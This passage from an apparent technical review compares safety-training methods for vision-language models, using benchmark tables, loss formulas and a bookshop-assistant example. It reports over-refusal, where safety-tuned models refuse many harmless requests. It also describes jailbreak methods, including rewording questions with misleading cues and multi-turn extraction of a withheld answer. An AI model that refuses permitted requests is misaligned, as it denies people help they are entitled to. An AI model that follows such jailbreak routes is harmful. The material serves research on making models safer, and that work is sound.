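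The team tried this at two points in a model's training. The "mixed" version adds VLGuard to LLaVA-1.5's original instruction-tuning data, and VLGuard makes up about 0.3 per cent of the combined set. The "post-hoc" version trains the finished model on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own data, which takes less than an hour on two A100 processors. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are below. In the first three columns of figures, an answer is any reply without a standard refusal phrase.

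| Training data | Harmful question, harmless image: answered | Harmful image: answered | FigStep: answered | Harmless XSTest questions: answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| VLGuard alone | 0.5% | 0.0% | – | 41.6% |
| VLGuard post-hoc, with ordinary examples | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| VLGuard mixed into the original data | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 82.4% |
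| Text-only safety data, with ordinary examples | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% | – |

The second row shows why the ordinary examples were added. A third of VLGuard's pairs are harmless, yet the model trained on VLGuard alone refused more than half of XSTest's harmless questions. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples restored most of the answers. Using 5,000 text-only examples from another dataset instead worked about as well.

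The drop from 87.5 to 0.9 per cent probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because VLGuard's test questions come from the same generator as its training questions, and counting refusal phrases favours a model that has just been trained to produce them. But FigStep was not in the training data, and three human judges, comparing answers without knowing which model produced them, also preferred the fine-tuned LLaVA models on at least 90 per cent of the harmful requests. They had no consistent preference on harmless requests with harmless pictures. A model trained without any privacy examples still refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the test, which could be real generalisation or a general readiness to refuse suspicious-looking pictures.

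### The price in refused harmless requests

Two of the models that Zong and colleagues released clearly show the drawback of safety fine-tuning. The Clean version of LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained without safety data, while the Mixed version was trained on the original data plus VLGuard. Mixed's training data also includes the flagged harmful examples that were left out of Clean's, which if anything should have made Mixed the more permissive of the two.

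When Zhang and colleagues attached a blank image, Clean refused 29.3 per cent of the harmful requests and 4.8 per cent of the harmless ones, while Mixed refused 95.4 and 71.9 per cent. The separation $d'$ between harmful and harmless requests is almost the same for both models (1.12 for Clean and 1.10 for Mixed). Mixed refuses more of both because its refusal threshold $c$ is lower (−1.13, compared with 1.10 for Clean), so the refusal rate on harmful requests alone makes safety training look more effective than it was. With no image attached, Mixed already refused 56.8 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with 20.9 per cent for Clean.

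On these requests, VLGuard made the model far more likely to refuse but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The model did get better at this on XSTest, where $d'$ rises from 1.98 for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B to about 2.68 for Mixed, based on the figures in Zong and colleagues' paper. The most likely reason for the difference is that many of Zhang and colleagues' harmless requests are borderline. A business whose customers ask only plainly harmless questions might therefore never notice the problem.

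Safety fine-tuning can degrade newer models more. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* reports that the post-hoc recipe lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score on a benchmark of questions about several images from 62.9 to 45.8 per cent. Most of the failed answers began with an apology, so the model hadn't necessarily lost the skill, but a user would still get no answer. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Rong and colleagues (2026), in which VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate for harmless requests on the MOSSBench benchmark from 21.0 to 95.0 per cent. Training on another safety dataset, Think-in-Safety, raised it to 64.0 per cent.

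### Learning the wording instead of the harm

Chen and colleagues traced some of this to the wording of the training questions. VLGuard's harmful and harmless questions differ in phrasing as well as content, and a model can lower its training error by using either difference. To find out which one the Mixed model relied on, the team rephrased test questions so that their phrasing was typical of one category but their content belonged to the other.

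Attack success on VLGuard's harmful questions rose from 0.2 to 55.0 per cent when they were reworded with a misleading cue and three attempts were allowed per question. The extra attempts alone cannot explain the rise, because paraphrases without the cue still failed. The opposite change to harmless questions raised refusals from 4.5 to 91.8 per cent in a single attempt. Both the missed harm and the over-refusal come from relying on how a question is phrased. VLGuard's reported near-zero attack success rates therefore hold only for questions phrased the way its generator phrased them.

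As an alternative, the team tried machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose an ability without giving it a refusal to copy. One version pushes the model's internal state on harmful inputs towards a random vector:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\, \lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert_2^2 .$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the model's state at a chosen layer for the harmful input $x$, $v$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ (unrelated to the refusal threshold) sets its size. A second term preserves performance on harmless inputs. Because the training contains no refusals, the model cannot learn to link any phrasing to them. After the same rephrasing, 10.2 per cent of attacks succeeded and the model refused 7.6 per cent of harmless questions. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions fell by one to two points on three of the four benchmarks.

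The unlearned model refused only 4.8 per cent of the original harmful questions and gave an irrelevant reply to 94.0 per cent. In the shop, a customer who asks for the murderer's name would hear about the cover design instead. That keeps the secret, but the customer never learns that the assistant won't answer, and a developer reading the logs would have trouble telling a safe reply from a confused one.

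### Whether the training data needs images

Images are expensive to collect and slow to train on, so Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) asked in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* whether developers could do safety fine-tuning without them. Every input to a vision-language model passes through the language model, so if that part stops producing harmful text, it might not matter whether a request arrives as text or as an image.

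Their method, textual unlearning, removes the image from the training examples altogether and updates only the language model. Each update combines three errors:

$$\sigma_{t+1} = \sigma_t - \nabla\big(-0.5\, l_{\text{harm}} + l_{\text{refuse}} + l_{\text{keep}}\big).$$

Here $\sigma_t$ stands for the language model's parameters at step $t$, and the formula omits the learning rate. $l_{\text{harm}}$ is the error in predicting a harmful answer. Its minus sign means training increases this error, making the harmful answer less probable. Lowering $l_{\text{refuse}}$ makes a refusal more probable in its place. The last term, $l_{\text{keep}}$, measures how far the model's word probabilities on harmless questions have drifted from those of the original model. Unlike the unlearning in *Safety Mirage*, this version includes refusals.

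The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B this way and tested it on two collections of image-and-text jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Attack success, as scored by the judge model Llama Guard, fell from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent on one and from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent on the other. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions stayed at about 68 per cent. Training took 2.2 hours, compared with about 14 for the methods that used images. LLaVA-1.6, which is based on a different language model, gave similar results.

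The comparison is somewhat unfair to image-based training, because FigStep is small and contains only one kind of attack. Fine-tuning on its pictures of written instructions left attack success at 61.1 and 38.2 per cent, but fine-tuning on a broader set of image-and-text attacks left it at 7.9 and 6.8 per cent, close to the rates for textual unlearning. The researchers conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes pictures. Textual unlearning also lowered a reward model's average score for LLaVA-1.5's answers to held-out typed questions from 0.49 to 0.31, a decline that visual accuracy did not reveal. LLaVA-1.6's score fell much less. None of the tests used harmless requests that sound risky, so a greater general tendency to refuse could explain some of the success.

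A more basic objection is that some tests barely measure how safely a model handles images. According to *Rethinking Bottlenecks*, the work behind the VLSBench benchmark showed that safety learned from text helps only where the question gives away what is harmful in the picture, a problem called visual leakage. If a customer photographs a novel and types "Who is the murderer in this book?", a model could refuse without looking at the photograph. If the customer photographs the final page and types "What does this say?", only the picture shows that the answer would spoil the ending. A test full of the first kind of question rewards text training. VLSBench instead puts the harmful intent in the images. One of the examples in Chakraborty and colleagues' paper has visual leakage, because the question about the objects in the picture already makes a criminal purpose clear.

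If leakage explains why text-only training works, the benefit should vanish on tests where neither the question nor the picture is harmful alone. SIUO and MSSBench are tests of this harder kind. MSSBench pairs the same question with two pictures, one that makes it safe to answer and one that calls for a warning. The table shows results from *Rethinking Bottlenecks* for InternVL2.5-8B. The last two rows are for training on example answers that include reasoning.

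| Training of InternVL2.5-8B | MM-SafetyBench: attack success | JailbreakV: attack success | SIUO: safe replies | MSSBench, unsafe situation: correct | MSSBench, safe situation: correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15.6% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 3.0% | 99.7% |
| Text-only refusals | 2.5% | 6.4% | 20.6% | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | – | – | – | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| VLGuard with reasoning | 0.7% | 3.7% | 64.2% | 35.4% | 88.3% |
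| MIS | 0.5% | 3.2% | 71.3% | 40.0% | 87.7% |

As the VLSBench argument predicts, text-only training cut attack success on MM-SafetyBench and JailbreakV by about two-thirds or more but did not reduce it on SIUO or MSSBench. Zong and colleagues had similarly found that text-only training barely lowered the rate at which LLaVA answered VLGuard's harmful questions (from 87.5 to 85.1 per cent). FigStep is harder to classify because text-only training cut attack success there from 50.0 to 3.6 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-13B but only from 38.8 to 30.6 per cent in InternVL2.5-8B.

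All of these text-only comparisons used ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, so they do not test textual unlearning directly. Still, text alone cannot teach a model which pictures change the meaning of an innocent question. Text-only training takes few resources and can stop a model from answering openly harmful questions that happen to come with an image, but for subtler cases the training data probably needs pictures.

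### Example answers that include reasoning

Adding pictures to the training examples doesn't by itself solve the problem of blanket refusal. On MSSBench, InternVL2.5-8B after ordinary VLGuard training handled 60.3 per cent of the unsafe situations correctly, up from 3.0 per cent, but it also mishandled more than a third of the safe ones. The researchers blamed the example answers. VLGuard's refusals give reasons, often at some length, but most open with the same apology, which a model can produce without having worked out what is wrong.

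They first kept VLGuard's harmful requests and had a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, write new answers that briefly explain why each request is unsafe before giving a safe reply. They then built a new dataset, MIS (Multi-Image Safety), whose examples each have two pictures. Suppose a customer sends the shop's assistant a page of portraits introducing a novel's characters and an illustration of an arrest from the last chapter, and asks, "Which person in the first picture is in the second?" Either picture alone reveals little. A good example answer would describe both, explain that matching them would reveal the murderer, and offer to talk about the characters instead.

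To build MIS, the team used language models to write questions about pairs of objects and an image generator to draw the objects. People and GPT-4o then filtered the questions and images. Questions with dangerous wording went into a training set of 4,000 examples, and neutrally worded ones went into a test set of 2,185. InternVL2.5-78B again wrote the answers, describing the pictures and reasoning about the intent before replying. The team added only 500 ordinary examples, or 11 per cent of the total.

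After this training, InternVL2.5-8B's attack success on the MIS test fell from 80.1 to 0.2 per cent when the pictures showed something openly harmful, and from 84.5 to 0.2 per cent when they did not. Because the intent was clear from the training questions but not from the test questions, the model must have learned more than a list of bad phrases. But the test contains no harmless pairs of pictures, so a model that warned about every pair would also score perfectly. The average score on five general benchmarks rose slightly, from 60.5 to 61.3 per cent, so the model at least does not refuse every question about images.

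MSSBench is the better check because it includes both safe and unsafe situations. A model that reacted in the same way to every picture would average 50 per cent across the two. InternVL2.5-8B averaged 51.3 before any safety training, 61.8 after VLGuard, 61.9 after VLGuard with reasoning and 63.8 after MIS. Qwen2-VL-7B did worse with reasoning than without it, averaging 57.1 compared with 63.2. By this measure, adding reasoning to the example answers mostly led to fewer needless warnings but more missed ones. A developer may well want that trade-off, and the model kept its general abilities, but its ability to tell safe situations from unsafe ones improved much less than the MIS scores suggest.

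Whether a model refuses a harmful request also depends on the task. In *Visual Grounding Safety*, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0 per cent of harmful requests when they were questions to answer in words, but only 9.7 per cent when they asked it to locate something in the picture. Fine-tuning on examples of both forms raised the rates to 92.9 and 96.5 per cent respectively.

### Adversarial training

All the training examples so far are ordinary pictures. Zong and colleagues also attacked their fine-tuned LLaVA models with optimised images. The attack raised the rate of toxic answers, but the rate stayed below the original model's. The increase is expected because anyone with the fine-tuned parameters can repeat the optimisation on the new model.

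Adversarial training puts that computation inside the training loop. The survey by Li and colleagues describes it as repeatedly generating adversarial examples and training the model to handle them correctly. For refusals, with an image $I$, a text $T$ and the desired answer $y$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta;\, I + \delta,\, T,\, y)\Big].$$

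The inner part searches for the pixel change $\delta$ that makes the desired answer least probable, without changing any colour value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part then adjusts the parameters so that the model still gives the desired answer.

Developers can apply adversarial training to the image encoder, the connector or the language model. An adversarially trained image encoder learns to produce nearly the same vectors for a picture and its altered copy. This needs no examples of refusals and helps with any task, but the encoder does not learn what is harmful, so a picture that openly shows or spells out a harmful request still gets through. Training the connector involves far fewer parameters and does not change how the language model responds to typed requests. Training the language model can teach it to refuse, but risks the same over-refusal as VLGuard unless the data also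 contains altered pictures with harmless questions.

The method is slow. If the inner search takes ten steps, each example takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning. Training this way also tends to make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Image classifiers trained this way have long been less accurate on unaltered pictures, and the loss generally grows with $\epsilon$, because an encoder that ignores small pixel differences also ignores some that carry information. A vision-language model would probably first get worse at reading small print and recognizing fine detail, which is a problem for an assistant whose customers photograph book covers. Protection is also strongest against the kind and size of change used in training, and an attacker can choose a different one.

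## Preference training and reinforcement learning for safety

Models fine-tuned on VLGuard often learn to refuse particular phrasings rather than harmful requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning score bad answers as well as good ones, so a developer can penalise a needless refusal as directly as a harmful answer. How much this helps depends on which answers the developer compares and how well the score matches what the developer wants.

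### Learning from pairs of answers

Each example for direct preference optimisation (DPO) has an image $I$, a question $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The method assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score $r$ and that a judge prefers $y^+$ with probability $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. RLHF would estimate $r$ with a reward model, then look for a model $\pi_\theta$ that earns high rewards while staying close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model for that goal satisfies

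$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)} + k(I,x),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The term $k$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This removes the need for a reward model and leaves a loss that uses only the model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I,x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid I,x)}\right]\right).$$

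In the bookshop pair, the preferred answer declines to name the murderer and the rejected one gives the name. If training moves their log ratios from 0 to +2 and −3 respectively, the refusal becomes about 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start, and the spoiler about one-twentieth as probable. The log ratios now differ by 5, which $\beta = 0.1$ scales to 0.5, so the loss falls from about 0.69 to $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$.

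The loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios, so values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.47, even though the polite refusal would then be less probable than before training. The loss does not control which other answers gain that probability. It also does not force the model to use the image, so if the better answer can be identified from the question alone, the model can learn the preference from the text.

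### What training on SPA-VL changed

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 100,788 preference examples, 93,258 of them for training. The images come from LAION-5B, a public collection of web pictures, and cover 53 types of harm. For each image, Google's Gemini models wrote a simple question, a harder question and a harder statement. Twelve models supplied answers, including a jailbroken version of Gemini used to obtain bad ones. GPT-4V then compared two answers to each question for both harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the team kept only consistent verdicts. People agreed with GPT-4V on 94 to 98 per cent of a sample.

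A safety classifier flagged 11.7 per cent of the preferred answers and 42.2 per cent of the rejected ones as unsafe. Most rejected answers were therefore safe by this measure, and some preferred answers were only the less harmful of two bad ones.

The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on 30,000 preference pairs, updating the connector and the language model. Attack success fell from 20.5 to 0.6 per cent on MM-SafetyBench, which includes harmful requests with generated pictures and with pictures of text. On AdvBench, a set of typed harmful requests, it fell from 98.1 per cent to zero. PPO on 90,000 pairs gave similar results. DPO achieved most of the improvement on MM-SafetyBench with 5,000 pairs, which reduced attack success to 4.5 per cent.

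Training the model to refuse typed requests was easier than training it to refuse requests with pictures. Using LoRA instead of updating all the language model's parameters still reduced attack success on AdvBench to zero, but reduced it only to 9.8 per cent on MM-SafetyBench. For generated pictures without writing, the attack success rate stayed at 7.7 per cent.

Another experiment shows that the rejected answers matter. The team trained several models on about 10,000 pairs each, then tested them on typed harmful requests with an added phrase that pushes the model to comply. The attack succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time when the pairs came from only the three safest models, 60.8 per cent when they came from only the five least safe, and 6.5 per cent when they came from all twelve. Good answers alone did not teach the model what to avoid, and the least safe models supplied too few good answers.

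DPO on 30,000 pairs lowered LLaVA's score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, from 85.9 to 78.6. Scores on seven other general benchmarks moved by at most four points. The original safety tests did not measure refusals of harmless requests that sound risky, but *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later did so for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. After SPA-VL training, the model's refusals of these requests rose from 8.5 to 17.5 per cent on one benchmark and from 17.0 to 27.0 per cent on another. Preference training made this model more cautious in general, as fine-tuning on VLGuard often does.

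### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

A single preference label cannot record that one answer is more helpful and the other is safer. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels the two qualities separately. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, is built from about 32,000 questions about pictures in 20 categories of harm. Each pair of answers has one label for the more helpful answer and another for the safer one, along with grades of harm from minor to severe. On the safety scale, a bare refusal scores lower than a reply that warns the user and explains the danger.

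The team also checked how much the pictures contribute to the harm. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 3.6 per cent of BeaverTails-V questions without the picture and 27.6 per cent with it. For SPA-VL, the rate rose only from 4.0 to 10.8 per cent. This suggests that a model can learn much of SPA-VL from the text. But with LLaVA-1.5-7B the rises were much closer, at 21.6 percentage points for BeaverTails-V and 18.8 for SPA-VL, so the contrast comes mainly from Qwen2-VL-7B.

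Ji and colleagues train two scoring models on these labels. The reward model $R$ estimates helpfulness, and the cost model $C$ estimates harm, with positive values for unsafe answers and negative values for safe ones. Training then looks for the most helpful model whose average cost stays under a limit $b$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(I,x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(I,x,y)] \le b.$$

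To enforce the limit, the method subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a number $\lambda$, which changes during training. With $J_C$ for the current average cost and $\alpha$ for a step size, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b),$$

and the method keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a fixed maximum. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the limit is zero and the average cost is 0.5, $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 and harmful answers become more expensive. If the average cost drops to −0.2, $\lambda$ falls by 0.02 and helpfulness counts for relatively more.

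The original model broke the limit, so $\lambda$ quickly rose to its maximum during training. It stayed there while the model became safer, then oscillated and finally fell to zero. Without this maximum, training could collapse. Training with a fixed $\lambda$ was also fragile, and extreme values produced gibberish. When $\lambda$ was adjusted during training, Qwen2-VL-7B ended with win rates of about 70 per cent for both helpfulness and safety, whatever its starting value.

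A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, here GPT-4o, prefers the new model's answer to the original's, so 50 per cent means no change. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Safe RLHF-V reached win rates of 58 to 85 per cent on safety and 61 to 81 per cent on helpfulness across five test sets. Training on one quality alone gave less balanced results. On BeaverTails-V, DPO on the helpfulness labels had a safety win rate of 23.5 per cent, while PPO on the safety labels reached 95.7 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for Safe RLHF-V. Separate scores let a developer improve both qualities at once, but with a smaller safety gain than training on safety alone.

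Win rates do not measure how many answers are still harmful. Zhu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, applied Safe RLHF-V to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that attack success on the JailbreakV benchmark barely fell, from 44.3 to 43.8 per cent. SPA-VL training lowered it to 21.5 per cent.

The cost model could explain a weak result on jailbreaks, because it is imperfect and needed much more data than the reward model. After 5,000 comparisons, it predicted the safer answer 54.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, while the reward model predicted the more helpful one 82.2 per cent of the time. Even after 30,000, the cost model misclassified about one answer in ten as safe or unsafe.

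The limit also applies to an average. Ji and colleagues write it as a condition on every answer, but training adjusts $\lambda$ using only $J_C$. If 95 answers in 100 have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of +1, the average is −0.9, so the model meets a limit of zero even if those five answers cover every request of one kind.

### Rewards from fixed rules

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, replace the learned scoring models with rules that a program can check. They train versions of Qwen3-VL that write out their reasoning before answering. The model must describe the image, label the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and then either answer or refuse. Its reward is

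$$R = \mathbb{I}_{\text{format}} \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}).$$

$\mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0 if the combined image-text label is wrong. If that label is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 for a correct image label and 0.25 for a correct text label. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 only if the combined label is right and the model acts on it by refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one.

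When a photograph of a novel's cast list is paired with the question "Which of these people did it?", only the combination is unsafe. A reply that correctly labels the image, the question and their combination, then declines to answer, scores 1. A reply that mislabels the question but still declines scores 0.875. A reply that labels all three correctly but names the culprit scores 0.5, and one that labels the combination safe scores 0.

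The algorithm GRPO then compares each reply with the others to the same request. For reply $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \delta},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The four rewards above have a mean of about 0.59 and give advantages of about 1.04, 0.72, −0.24 and −1.53. Training makes the first two replies more probable and the last two less probable. The actual training used eight replies per request.

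The training set has about 3,000 image-and-text pairs, mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, with 300 written requests turned into pictures. GPT-5 scored the safety of the image, the text and the combination from 0 to 10. The team kept only pairs that GPT-5 scored confidently and whose scores were all clearly low or clearly high. This filtering makes the rewards more reliable but removes borderline requests, where a shift in the refusal threshold matters most.

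Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average safety score rose from 84.4 to 99.6 out of 100 on FigStep and from 86.5 to 94.3 on SIUO, where each image and question is harmless on its own. The SIUO gain is more informative because the training data already contained requests in picture form like FigStep's. Refusals of harmless requests on MOSSBench fell by one point, to 20.0 per cent, and the average score on five general benchmarks rose from 78.0 to 78.8. A reward that penalises needless refusals can therefore avoid the blanket caution that VLGuard training produced in the same model.

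The rules are easy to check but crude, because the program detects a refusal by looking for words such as "sorry", "cannot" or "unsafe". A helpful answer that warns a user about an unsafe ladder could lose its behaviour reward, while an apology followed by harmful instructions could earn it. A useless answer to a safe question also counts as correct behaviour if it contains none of the listed words.

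### Learning from a better-informed copy

A single reward for a whole reply does not show which part was harmful or too cautious. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a method that gives feedback on every token. The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher stays fixed and receives a note about what the user may intend, while the student learns from the image and request alone. For the cast list, the note might record that the question probably concerns a crime in the novel and that the customer may already have finished the book.

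The student writes one answer. At each position $t$, both copies assign probabilities to the next token, given the part of the student's answer written so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities $p_t$ towards the teacher's $q_t$ over the $L$ tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Because the student wrote the answer, it gets corrections for its own mistakes, which another model's example answers might never contain. After training, the developer discards the teacher and the notes.

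The notes have to stay close to the evidence. In a test without training, Deng and colleagues gave the teacher existing notes from another dataset, and its first-sentence refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 45.0 per cent. Many of those notes described harmful motives that neither the picture nor the text supported. The team then wrote new notes that list what is visible, what remains unclear and which harmless explanations are plausible, without safety labels or instructions to refuse. With the new notes, the first-sentence refusal rate was 12.1 per cent, and the share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 25.0 to 41.7 per cent.

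The team then trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on 1,447 image-and-request pairs with these notes, plus 2,500 ordinary conversations. They also applied earlier methods to the same model. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model gave both the top safety score and at least two out of three for helpfulness.

| Test set | Original | VLGuard | SPA-VL | SafeGRPO | Intent notes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
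| SIUO and HoliSafe | 43.9% | 40.8% | 50.3% | 45.4% | 53.5% |
| BeaverTails-V | 31.0% | 8.5% | 44.0% | 30.5% | 49.0% |
| MSSBench | 39.0% | 32.5% | 35.5% | 38.8% | 39.0% |
| MOSSBench | 29.3% | 8.0% | 36.3% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 30.3% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |

Training on SPA-VL's 30,000 preference pairs worked better than SafeGRPO on four of the five sets, and SafeGRPO scored slightly below the original model on three. The two studies used different versions of Qwen3-VL and different measures, which may explain why this seems to contradict SafeGRPO's own results. A bare refusal can score well for safety alone but is unlikely to count as helpful, which would also explain VLGuard's 0.3 per cent. The intent notes had the highest or joint highest score on every set, but some margins were tiny. Their lead over SPA-VL on MOSSBench was two requests out of 300.

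The better evidence for the notes comes from a test in which the team trained the model with notes that belonged to other requests. Its score on SIUO and HoliSafe was 43.6 per cent, about the same as the original model's. With no notes, it scored 46.1 per cent. The benefit therefore depends on information about the particular image and request. The method took 8 hours on one processor, compared with 41 for SafeGRPO, because it needs one reply per request instead of eight. Even at its best score, nearly half the replies fell short of the standard for safety and helpfulness.

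### Conversations with several turns

A customer who cannot get the murderer's name directly might ask who appears in the last chapter, then who leaves in a police car, and then whether that person is in a photograph of the cast list. The customer does not ask for the name in any of these questions, but the answers together reveal it. A model trained on single questions has not been trained to track what its earlier replies revealed.

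Zhu and colleagues built a training set of 11,270 conversations, averaging four turns and about 1.5 images each. Language models played both the attacker and the assistant, and the team kept only conversations that several judge models unanimously approved. Training begins with 500 single-turn examples that teach the model to refuse and explain why. Without this stage, the model often answered even after recognising a harmful purpose.

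The second stage uses GRPO, with a larger model scoring each turn for safety $s_t$ and helpfulness $h_t$. Some turns count for more than others. If $\bar s_t$ and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ are the mean and variance of the safety scores over eight attempts, then

$$U_t = \mathrm{Var}_t\, e^{-\bar s_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}, \qquad r = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(0.1\,h_t + s_t).$$

The formula gives extra weight $\alpha_t$ to turns where the model is sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe. But when all eight attempts at a turn are equally unsafe, the variance is zero and so is $U_t$, just as when all eight are safe. Zhu and colleagues argue that the exponential term handles consistently unsafe turns, but that term multiplies the variance, so it has no effect when the variance is zero.

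Training on conversations cut attack success against Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48.9 to 28.1 per cent on eight-turn conversations from the SafeMT benchmark. Two methods that train on single turns, Safe RLHF-V and SPA-VL, reached 42.2 and 30.9 per cent, so the advantage over SPA-VL was only about three points. The difference in helpfulness was larger. GPT-4o preferred the conversation-trained model's answers to the original model's in 63.2 per cent of comparisons, compared with 33.5 per cent for SPA-VL. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, training on conversations also slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests on both over-refusal benchmarks, whereas SPA-VL increased them. Zhu and colleagues caution that robustness to deliberate jailbreaks remains uncertain.

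### Everyday risks outside the training data

Most safety datasets contain requests that are plainly about crime, violence or abuse. Lou, Xu and colleagues released SaLAD, a benchmark of 2,013 ordinary questions with real photographs, in *When Helpers Become Hazards* (January 2026). In one example, a user asks whether a plant makes the room look better, and the photograph shows the pot on top of an air conditioner, where vibration could shake it loose. The user means no harm, but acting on a careless answer could be dangerous. For unsafe cases, a reply counts as correct only if it identifies and explains the risk, so a bare refusal fails. For safe cases, the model has to answer.

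Of the 18 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, giving a correct warning in 57.2 per cent of unsafe cases. The average was about 31 per cent. Lou and colleagues then trained three open models on VLGuard, MIS or SPA-VL and tested them on 400 of the questions, which the results imply were split evenly between safe and unsafe cases.

| Model and training | Safe cases answered | Unsafe cases with a correct warning |
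|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, original | 94.0% | 32.0% |
| + VLGuard | 54.5% | 29.5% |
| + MIS | 94.5% | 24.5% |
| + SPA-VL | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 100.0% | 33.0% |
| + VLGuard | 94.5% | 43.5% |
| + MIS | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| + SPA-VL | 100.0% | 35.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, original | 97.5% | 28.5% |
| + VLGuard | 95.5% | 19.0% |
| + MIS | 99.5% | 37.0% |
| + SPA-VL | 99.0% | 42.5% |

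SPA-VL was the only training set that improved all three models, by 9, 2 and 14 points. The test had about 200 unsafe cases, so Qwen's two-point gain could easily be due to chance. MIS improved two models but made Llama worse. VLGuard gave Qwen its largest gain but lowered the other two models' scores. After VLGuard training, Llama refused so often that it answered only 54.5 per cent of the safe questions. No combination of model and training set produced correct warnings in as many as half of the unsafe cases.

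SaLAD's scoring penalises VLGuard because it counts "I can't assist with that" as a failure, even though the reply gives no dangerous advice. MIS avoids that problem, but models trained on it often failed to identify the hazard. SPA-VL caused no over-refusal on SaLAD, although it made LLaVA-NeXT over-refuse harmless requests that sound risky. The original models answered 94 to 100 per cent of SaLAD's safe questions, so most of these questions are probably far enough from the refusal threshold that a moderately more cautious model would still answer them.

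Missing knowledge does not explain the poor results, since models answered over 80 per cent correctly when Lou and colleagues turned the relevant safety facts into text-only multiple-choice questions. Removing the photographs from the original test lowered correct warnings by only 6.5 to 9.5 points in the three models, so most of the warnings they gave with the photograph may have come from general caution about the question. These models often contain the knowledge that a loose object above head height is dangerous but fail to apply it when a photograph shows one.

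### Why good rewards on known cases are not enough

DPO, Safe RLHF-V and SafeGRPO all optimise averages over the requests in a training set. Two models that answer those requests identically get the same score, whatever they do with other requests. Suppose every forbidden question in the bookshop's training data contains "murderer", "culprit" or "ending". A model that understands what spoils a novel and a model that only reacts to those three words both earn the full reward. They behave differently when a customer photographs the last page and asks the assistant to read it aloud. More training on the same examples may not separate the two models, since both already have the highest possible score. The penalty for drifting from the starting model does not solve this either, because the methods compute it on the training requests too.

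GRPO also depends on the model producing a good answer by itself. If all eight replies to an unfamiliar request comply with it and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the comparison doesn't train the model to refuse. Training on example refusals can help the model start refusing, as it did in the multi-turn training, but the developer has to anticipate that kind of request.

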